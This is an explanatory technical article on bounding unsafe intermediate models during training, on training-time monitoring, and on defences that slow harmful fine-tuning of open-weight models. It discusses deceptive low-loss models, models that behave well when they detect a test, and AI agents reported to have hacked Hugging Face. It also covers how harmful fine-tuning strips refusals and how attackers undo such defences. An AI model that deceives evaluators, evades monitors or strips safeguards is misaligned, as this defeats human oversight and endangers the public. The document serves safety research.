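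| Time | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability of being in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 7.4 | 0.67 | 2% |
| log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 5 | 0.87 | 75% |
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.93 | 36% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.99 | 0.4% |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 1 | 0.003% |

The average loss falls throughout training, and the final model is almost certainly safe. But at t = log 2, the model is about 24,000 times as likely to be in the failure region as at equilibrium, because the region lies between the starting point and the minimum.

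Shorter steps don't reduce this risk. The mean reaches 5 after about 70 steps with η = 0.01 and about 7,000 with η = 0.0001, but the probability of being in A at that point is still about 75%. Shorter steps also produce more unsafe intermediate models, because the mean takes 41 steps to go from 6 to 4 with η = 0.01 and about 4,100 with η = 0.0001. A long step can even skip the region. Without noise, gradient descent with η = 1 goes from 10 to 0 in one step.

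### The main bound

Oberman proves that, at every time t,

P(θ_t ∈ A) ≤ π(A) + √(χ₀²·π(A))·e^(−mt)

- π(A) is the equilibrium probability of the failure region.
- χ₀² measures how far the starting distribution is from equilibrium. It is the equilibrium average of (starting density ÷ equilibrium density − 1)², so it is zero if the two are the same and infinite if training starts from a single point.
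- m is the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction. The theorem requires it to be positive everywhere, a condition known as strong convexity.

The proof tracks the ratio of the current density to the equilibrium density. The typical difference between this ratio and 1 shrinks at least as fast as e^(−mt). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the probability of A differs from its equilibrium value π(A) by at most that typical difference times √π(A).

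The second term eventually vanishes, but this can take a long time. Suppose the example starts from a normal distribution with mean 10 and variance 1. The failure region then has a probability of 0.003% both at the start and at equilibrium, but 68% at t = log 2. Since χ₀² is about e¹⁰⁰, the bound stays above 1 until t ≈ 45 and doesn't fall to twice the equilibrium probability until t ≈ 55. The true probability falls to that level at t ≈ 4.1.

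Fine-tuning starts from one known model, which makes χ₀² infinite, so a developer would have to start the calculation a little later, once noise has spread the distribution. For the run that starts at exactly 10, starting the calculation at t = log 2 gives a χ₀² of about 500 million, and the probability is guaranteed to be at most twice its equilibrium value from t ≈ 16.

A training run can be likely to enter the unsafe region at some point even if the probability of being there is small at every moment. At equilibrium, the run in the example spends 0.003% of its time in A, so if training continued for a million units of time, it would spend about 30 of them there.

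### The local relaxation rate and the ceiling

For some regions, a faster rate, called the local relaxation rate, can replace m in the bound. Once training has reached equilibrium, learning the current parameters changes the estimated chance that the model will be in A later, but this effect fades with time. The local relaxation rate is the exponential rate at which it fades, taking all possible current parameters into account. It depends on the shape of A and is never below m.

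In the one-dimensional example, information about which side of the minimum the parameter is on fades most slowly. This information doesn't matter if A is symmetric about the minimum, so making A symmetric by adding a second failure region from −6 to −4 doubles the local rate from 1 to 2. With the spread-out start, the bound now guarantees at most twice the equilibrium probability from t ≈ 27 instead of t ≈ 55. But the model still has a 68% chance of being in A at t = log 2. A higher local rate makes the bound useful sooner, but it doesn't stop the run from crossing the region.

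A separate upper bound can rule out such a crossing. If the starting density is at most M times the equilibrium density everywhere, then P(θ_t ∈ A) never exceeds M·π(A). Starting from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance ½ gives M ≈ 3.8, so the probability of being between 4 and 6 at any given time stays below about 0.012%. Moving the mean to 10 raises M to about 4 × 10⁴³, which makes the bound useless. The bound therefore helps most when the starting distribution is close to equilibrium.

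With many parameters, the temporary rise can be much larger. Suppose 100 parameters start from a normal distribution centred on the minimum, noise spreads them outwards, and A is a patch √2 times as far from the minimum as they typically start. The chance of being in A can rise by a factor of 4.6 million. But if the loss curves equally in every direction, the chance can never exceed the share of directions that A covers. This protection weakens quickly when the curvature is uneven. With 10,000 parameters and curvatures that differ by 1%, Oberman's limit can be 4 × 10²¹ times A's share of directions.

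### How rare the region is at equilibrium

The main bound is useful only if π(A) is small. Oberman proves that π(A) falls exponentially with the number of parameters if the noise is large enough and the volume of the low-loss part of A doesn't grow too fast. He wrongly says this result covers regions defined by a bounded number of parameters. If we extend the example to a billion parameters with loss ½‖θ‖², each parameter has an independent standard normal distribution at equilibrium. If A is the set where the first parameter exceeds 4, then π(A) is 0.003% however many other parameters there are. This case matters because safety may depend on only a few directions in parameter space.

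When the noise is small, a different bound relies on the higher loss of unsafe parameters. For a quadratic loss, it gives useful information only if

loss gap > (L/m) × average excess loss at equilibrium

The loss gap is the difference between the lowest loss of any unsafe model and the minimum loss, and L/m is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. If this ratio is 100 and noise raises the average loss by 0.1, the loss gap must be at least 10. In a real network the ratio may be far larger.

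### Convexity and noise

Neural network losses are not strongly convex. The loss of the two-layer network, ½(ab − 1)², is flat along the curve ab = 1, so m is zero there. With equal noise in a and b, training has no equilibrium distribution, because the low-loss region extends so far that the integral of e^(−2f/σ²) is infinite. A penalty on distance from the starting model would make the integral finite.

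Oberman describes strong convexity as a model of fine-tuning or late training within one basin. The main bound also holds under a weaker condition, the Poincaré inequality (not the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality), which guarantees that the distribution settles at some positive rate. This guaranteed rate replaces m in the bound, but it can be extremely slow. For example, if the loss is a strongly convex bowl with bumps up to 0.1 high, and σ² = 0.01, the standard result gives a guaranteed rate of m divided by e²⁰ (about 500 million).

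The model also assumes that noise is equal in every direction, but batch noise is stronger in some directions than others. In the one-dimensional example, tripling σ triples the equilibrium standard deviation and raises π(A) from 0.003% to about 7%. A model with the right average noise could therefore badly underestimate the risk along a sensitive direction. Oberman leaves this problem unresolved. He does show that the main argument holds for discrete steps, given a suitable convergence bound, but the ceiling doesn't carry over to ordinary noisy gradient descent.

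### Unsafe models with low loss

The most important assumption is that unsafe parameters have visibly higher loss. Let a(θ) measure how unsafe a model is, with a = 0 at the minimum of the loss, and let A contain every model for which a(θ) exceeds a threshold. Oberman assumes that f(θ) ≥ ψ(a(θ)) for some increasing function ψ with ψ(0) = 0. Every model in A then has a loss gap of at least the value of ψ at the threshold.

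This assumption is often false in fine-tuning. In the original two-parameter example, the minimum itself violates the safety limit, so it lies in A. The same can happen when a developer fine-tunes a language model on maths problems, because the loss doesn't measure refusals.

Oberman acknowledges that a deceptive model with low loss violates the assumption by definition, and he says no argument based on the equilibrium distribution can cover such a model. For example, suppose the loss has two equally low minima along one parameter, one honest and one deceptive, and the deceptive minimum has a quarter of the honest one's curvature. With very little noise, the equilibrium distribution puts two-thirds of the probability at the deceptive minimum, because its basin is twice as wide.

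Oberman also argues that his dynamics rule out a training process that secretly steers towards another objective, since the updates depend only on the loss and random noise. His argument doesn't rule out a trained model that has low loss and an objective of its own.

### The Predictor safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Oberman wrote his analysis for the safety case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote. That safety case concerns Scientist AI, a proposed system whose central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that statements about the world are true.

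The Predictor learns to match the probabilities that follow from a fixed dataset and a prior. It may be trained to predict the consequences of its own answers, but never rewarded for bringing about particular consequences, which rules out reinforcement learning based on the effects of its answers. A separate guardrail uses the Predictor's harm estimates and withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated risk too much.

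Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harmful event by more than a chosen threshold, compared with never answering. Their theorem says that, at every training step t,

P(the Predictor is dangerous at step t) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is defined over narrow bands of Predictors with similar loss. It is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, under the random distribution from which training starts. C_bad is the most that training can multiply this fraction within a band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. The proof only adds up the bands, so the bound depends entirely on these two factors.

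They expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot seriously harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to make 100 wrong judgments for each user. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the dangerous fraction is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This estimate depends on independence, although the theorem doesn't. A neural network uses the same parameters for every judgment, so a single change that lowers all its harm estimates could cause all 10,000 mistakes. The dangerous fraction could then be close to 1%.

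The limit on C_bad is an assumption. Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing in training directly favours dangerous Predictors, although danger could happen to correlate with something that affects training, such as curvature. Curvature alone can produce a large C_bad. Let the loss be ½x² + 50y², and call a model dangerous if |y| is less than 0.001|x|. Start x and y from independent normal distributions with standard deviation 10. Among starting models with a loss near 12.5, about 0.6% are dangerous. Training shrinks y a hundred times as fast as x, so by t = 0.1 nearly every model with that loss is dangerous. That is about 167 times the starting fraction, although the loss has no term for danger.

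Oberman replaces this abstract training process with Langevin dynamics and bounds the probability directly. His assumption that unsafe models have higher loss is more plausible here than in ordinary fine-tuning, because the training questions must include questions about harm. But the loss gap may be small. If 1% of the training questions concern harm, and a dangerous Predictor's loss is 0.5 higher than a safe one's on those questions and equal on the rest, its overall loss is only 0.005 higher.

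Even without a bound on C_bad, Bengio and colleagues show that the deployed system is safe in the limit if the Predictor converges to the target probabilities and the guardrail is safe when it uses them. This result doesn't cover dangerous Predictors that arise earlier in training. Bengio and colleagues also suggest searching trained models for dangerous ones. Finding many with similar loss would show that the product of the two factors is large, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is small.

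### Step limits between tests

Regular tests can make a limit on step length much more useful. Suppose no step is longer than s and the developer tests the model every k steps. Then j steps after a test, the model is at most js from the last tested model and (k − j)s from the next one. The smaller of these distances is at most ks/2, so every untested model lies within ks/2 of a tested one.

With s = 0.01 and k = 100, the path between two tested models has a total length of at most 1, so every untested model on it is within 0.5 of the nearer tested model. The developer can tighten this bound by measuring the distance between the two tested models. If they are 0.8 apart, the path can stray at most 0.3 from the straight line joining them.

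In the earlier refusal example, the requirement is 85% and the refusal rate changes by at most K = 2 per unit of distance. If every test finds a rate of 95%, the rate between tests is at least

0.95 − 2 × ks/2

With s = 0.01, this stays at or above 85% if the developer tests every ten steps. The run can then continue as long as every test finds 95%, whereas without tests it had to end after five steps.

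However, the developer has this guarantee for the intermediate models only after the second test. Until then, the model could be moving directly away from the last tested one, and after six steps its refusal rate could be 83%. The next test would reveal a problem, but a model that acts during training might already have done harm. To prevent this, the developer would have to test every five steps, before the model could leave the safe radius.

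The allowed interval between tests depends on K, which nobody knows for a language model. Harmful fine-tuning destroyed Qwen2.5-7B's refusals in ten steps, over a distance of at most about 17, which gives some idea of the scale. For a model of that size, an Adam step with a learning rate of 0.00001 has a length of about 0.84. Testing every 40 steps could therefore miss an excursion of 16.8, about as long as the harmful one. In other directions, an even shorter distance may be enough to make the model unsafe.

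A step limit also makes it harder to cross an unsafe region between tests. If no step in the one-dimensional example is longer than 0.1, a run that crosses from 6 to 4 must produce at least 20 consecutive models inside the region. A test every 20 steps would catch one of them. A run that only clips the edge of a region could still escape detection. (Gaussian noise has no maximum length, so this requires clipping the whole update, including the noise.)

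All of this assumes that the test can detect an unsafe model, which requires measuring the unsafe behaviour on prompts that produce it. Refusal tests can miss emergent misalignment and backdoors, and counting refusals can hide a gradual decline in the probability of refusing. Measuring that probability directly would give earlier warning. Testing more often doesn't help if a deceptive model behaves well whenever it detects a test.

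Each test result is also only an estimate. With 1,000 independent prompts and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 3.9 percentage points. A measured refusal rate of 95% then means only that the true rate is at least 91.1% at that confidence level, which reduces the interval in the example from ten steps to six. Repeated tests need a larger margin because each adds another chance of error.

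### OpenAI's published training safeguards

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale. The pause came after OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added automated classifiers that inspect a model's internal activations at every token it generates, and other systems that investigate anything suspicious. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff can't identify a likely serious violation as a false alarm within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing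 cost of the activity it covers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training should run without live internet access, and that a model needs a safety review before the next stage of development. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports guidelines for reinforcement learning that include penalising models for exploiting their tests, tracking whether they recognise they are being tested, and pausing a run automatically when a monitor detects a serious problem.

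None of these measures limits how far an update can move the parameters. OpenAI may still use clipping or KL penalties as ordinary engineering, but it does not list them among these safeguards. An advantage of monitoring is that it works at any distance from the starting model. But it relies on the model's behavior, so it may miss a dangerous change that hasn't yet affected that behavior. If each update took five minutes and an alert took 30 minutes to arrive, six more updates could also happen before the alert.

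*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that companies' policies define when and how often to test models, typically including during training. To calculate ks/2, a developer would also need to record the length of every update between those tests.

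## Raising curvature to slow harmful retraining

All the limits described so far depend on the person training the model to apply them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain it with whatever data, optimiser and learning rate they like. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that access controls can't apply to such open-weight models. A developer who wants to limit other people's updates has to build the limit into the parameters before release.

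Reshaping a model's parameters so that the loss curves very sharply forces anyone retraining the model to take tiny steps. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this convergence-rate control. It aims to make harmful retraining take too many steps to be worthwhile.

### Tamper-resistant training

Earlier researchers tried to make safeguards survive retraining but had little theory to explain why their methods should work. One well-known method, TAR, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and presents it as the first method to withstand the paper's own rigorous testing.

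According to *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for such defences, papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best result under independent testing is only several hundred steps.

Rosati and colleagues retested ten published defences on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. They counted the training steps each model needed to get more than 60% of the answers right. At the highest learning rate they tried, an unprotected Llama model took 10 steps and the TAR model took 66. The most durable defence, which removes dangerous text from the pretraining data, lasted 126 steps. At the lowest learning rate, the TAR model still scored only 31% after 510 steps, so an evaluation at that rate alone would have made TAR look very strong.

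### Conditioning and training speed

The condition number κ is the largest curvature of the loss divided by the smallest. To see how it affects training, take

f(x, y) = ½(Lx² + y²)

The curvature is L along x and 1 along y, so κ = L. Each gradient descent step multiplies x by 1 − ηL and y by 1 − η. As before, η must stay below 2/L. The table uses η = 0.1/L, the cautious rule that Rosati and colleagues used in their tests on very small networks.

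| L | η | y is multiplied by | Steps until y is below 1% of its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 44 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 459 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 4,603 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 46,050 |

Raising the largest curvature from 1 to 1,000 makes training about a thousand times slower. The delay is entirely along y, since x still reaches 1% of its starting value in 44 steps. If the trainer instead keeps η at 0.1, each step multiplies x by −99 and the loss diverges.

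Raising curvature slows better optimisers less. For convex losses, when L rises a thousandfold, Nesterov's accelerated method needs only about 32 times as many steps to guarantee the same accuracy. No method that uses only gradients has a better worst-case rate.

Sharp curvature also causes no delay if the task only needs movement in the steep direction. The earlier two-layer network with output ab has a sharpness of about 10,000 at (0.01, 100). If someone retrains it from there to output 2 with η = 0.0001, a single step moves a from 0.01 to 0.02 and the output reaches 2, because the large gradient makes up for the small step size.

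### How singular values raise curvature

A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions, and the largest is the spectral norm. A network with three single-number layers and output abc shows why these values affect curvature. The slope of the output with respect to a is bc. If c increases by 0.01, this slope changes by 0.01b, so a large b makes the slope with respect to one layer very sensitive to changes in another. This sensitivity is a second derivative, and therefore an entry in the Hessian.

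In a real network the middle layer is a matrix B, and its largest singular value, σ₁(B), plays the part of b. Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound of the form

largest curvature ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(B) · σ(C) · cos φ₁ · cos φ₂

A and C are matrices that depend on the data and the rest of the network, and σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of A and C. The cosines measure how closely the directions stretched by one matrix align with those stretched by the next. If two of these directions are perpendicular, their cosine is zero and the bound provides no guarantee, so the team alters several singular values in several layers. In attention networks with only four dimensions, raising the chosen singular value from 1 to 1,000 increased the largest curvature of the output from about 2.5 to about 1,400 on average.

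The smoothness constant L is at least as large as this curvature, so gradient descent needs a smaller step size to remain stable as the curvature grows. Rosati and colleagues argue that a large enough increase in curvature makes the stable learning rate so small that updates have no effect. In 16-bit arithmetic, for example, adding a very small update to a weight can leave the stored weight unchanged.

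The formulas they cite for the number of steps are less conclusive. Each gives a number that is enough to guarantee a result, but a particular run may finish much sooner. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the whole approach, arguing that a high condition number is necessary for slow training but does not ensure it.

### What happened to protected models

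SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues' proposed method, multiplies the 25 largest singular values of selected layers by a factor α. It also adds neighbouring layers that cancel the effect on the output, so the model behaves as before but the curvature of its loss increases.

The team usually altered five randomly chosen layers, then retrained the model. A run ended when the model scored above 60% on the harmful task or when its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) doubled. They call the second outcome divergence and count it as a success for the defence, because an attacker wants a working model.

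The table shows the number of steps before a run ended and the final score, both averaged over three runs. The biology model had been trained to forget the material before these runs. "Harmful answers" is the share of replies that a classifier flagged.

| Task and model | α | Lowest learning rate | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Llama-3.1-8B | 1 (unprotected) | 120 steps, 62% | 33 steps, 65% |
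| | 1,000 | 176 steps, 42%, some diverged | 10 steps, 22%, all diverged |
| | 10,000 | 13 steps, 20%, all diverged | 10 steps, 19%, all diverged |
| Harmful answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 1 (unprotected) | 293 steps, 62% | 40 steps, 75% |
| | 1,000 | 33 steps, 67%, some diverged | 10 steps, 25%, some diverged |
| | 10,000 | 13 steps, 62%, some diverged | 10 steps, 16%, all diverged |
| | 1,000,000 | 10 steps, 4%, all diverged | 10 steps, 3%, all diverged |
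| Harmful answers, GPT-OSS-20B with LoRA | 1 (unprotected) | 580 steps, 61% | 193 steps, 62% |
| | 1,000 | 16 steps, 67%, some diverged | 10 steps, 26%, all diverged |
| | 10,000 | 10 steps, 26%, all diverged | 10 steps, 0%, all diverged |

With a large enough α, no run recovered the harmful capability. The protected models broke, usually within about ten steps, instead of learning slowly as the quadratic example would suggest. These results show that ordinary learning rates are too high for a protected model, but not how long retraining would take at a rate low enough to be stable. The team notes that even unprotected models failed to reach the target at rates below 0.000001, but those runs lasted only 510 steps.

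A moderate α can speed up harmful retraining. At the lowest learning rate, Llama reached a harmful score of 67% in 33 steps with α = 1,000, compared with 293 steps without protection. Some of this difference may be an artefact, because the classifier sometimes flags garbled text as harmful. But Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that a small increase in curvature can speed up training, because it enlarges the gradients without yet making the steps unstable. The two-layer network learned its new target in one step for the same reason.

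Three optimisers designed to adapt to curvature did not defeat the protection. Muon performed best, but all of its runs diverged at α = 100,000. In tests on the image generator Stable Diffusion, SpecDef stopped retraining from restoring the model's ability to generate nudity when applied with α = 10,000 to at least 25 layers. In a similar test with Van Gogh's style and equivalent settings, the model produced only black images after retraining.

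SpecDef had little effect on ordinary use. Scores on standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point, even with α at a billion. The added layers take up memory, and protecting every layer of a 360-million-parameter model increased it to 876 million parameters. More seriously, SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning as well as harmful, so a company that downloads the model can't adapt it to its own documents. This means premise 4 of the argument from staying close fails for every later trainer.

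### Slowing only the harmful task

In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) try to raise the condition number for a harmful task without raising it for others. They analyse an attacker who trains only a linear classifier on top of fixed features. If a matrix M produces the features, the Hessian is proportional to MᵀKM, where K describes how much the task's inputs vary in each direction.

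Suppose K is diag(100, 1) for the harmful task and diag(1, 100) for a harmless one, so both have a condition number of 100. Choosing M = diag(10, 1) changes these to diag(10,000, 1) and diag(100, 100), which raises the harmful task's condition number to 10,000 and lowers the harmless task's to 1. But if the two tasks have the same K, every choice of M affects them equally, so this method can't protect selectively. A harmful request and a harmless one written in the same language may well have similar K.

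On house-price data, the method raised the condition number about 19-fold for the task it was meant to block and lowered it to about a twentieth for the other task. The effect was smaller on deep image networks. With car recognition standing in for the harmful task, the condition number rose 2.4-fold for ResNet18 and 7.9-fold for a vision transformer. ResNet18's accuracy on its original task dropped from 68.2% to 62.4%, while the transformer's rose slightly. The attacker in these tests could not retrain the features, but nobody can impose that restriction on published weights.

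Nguyen and colleagues extend the idea to language models with a method called BECON. It adds terms to safety training that raise an estimate of the condition number on harmful data, and another term that shrinks the gradient on that data. They call a region with small gradients a plateau. An attacker who starts retraining there makes little progress at first, even in directions of high curvature.

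An ablation of BECON suggests that the plateau term accounts for most of the reduction in harmful answers. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on maths problems mixed with 20% harmful data led to harmful answers 23.9% of the time. The curvature terms alone lowered this to 20.1%, the plateau term alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%. This is only indirect evidence about curvature, because BECON estimates curvature crudely from the gradients of small batches.

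They also tested an attacker who trains only on harmful data. The table shows the percentage of answers that were harmful after different numbers of passes through that data. RepNoise is an earlier defence meant to scramble the model's internal representations of harmful text.

| Defence | 5 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |
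| RepNoise | 13.0% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |

BECON works very well against short attacks but hardly at all against long ones. Nguyen and colleagues say that it slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. Unlike SpecDef, it still allows harmless training. Accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 84.1% to 88.5% on news classification, but fell from 18.2% to 16.0% on maths. Before any fine-tuning, the protected model also scored about four points lower on two of four general benchmarks.

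### Limits that others can remove

Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of convergence-rate defences, including SpecDef, using resources that grow only linearly with model size. They conclude that this approach can't protect against a capable and determined adversary.

With projection, the trainer enforces a limit after every update, regardless of the data, whereas raising curvature only changes the starting parameters. After release, the attacker controls the training procedure and can change those parameters too, so nothing enforces a limit on updates.

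Even if the protection stayed in place, slow training would not establish premise 3, that training stays inside the safe region, because the attacker chooses the number of steps. The delay may also be short. If an unprotected model loses its safeguards in 30 steps, a thousandfold slowdown means 30,000 steps, which take a little over eight hours at one step per second. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly notes that even an attack that needs thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

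Convergence-rate control is more useful against accidents than against deliberate attacks. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, and a user who does this by mistake has no reason to look for a way around the protection. With SpecDef at a high α, that user would probably end up with a visibly broken model instead of a fluent one that has stopped refusing harmful requests without the user noticing.
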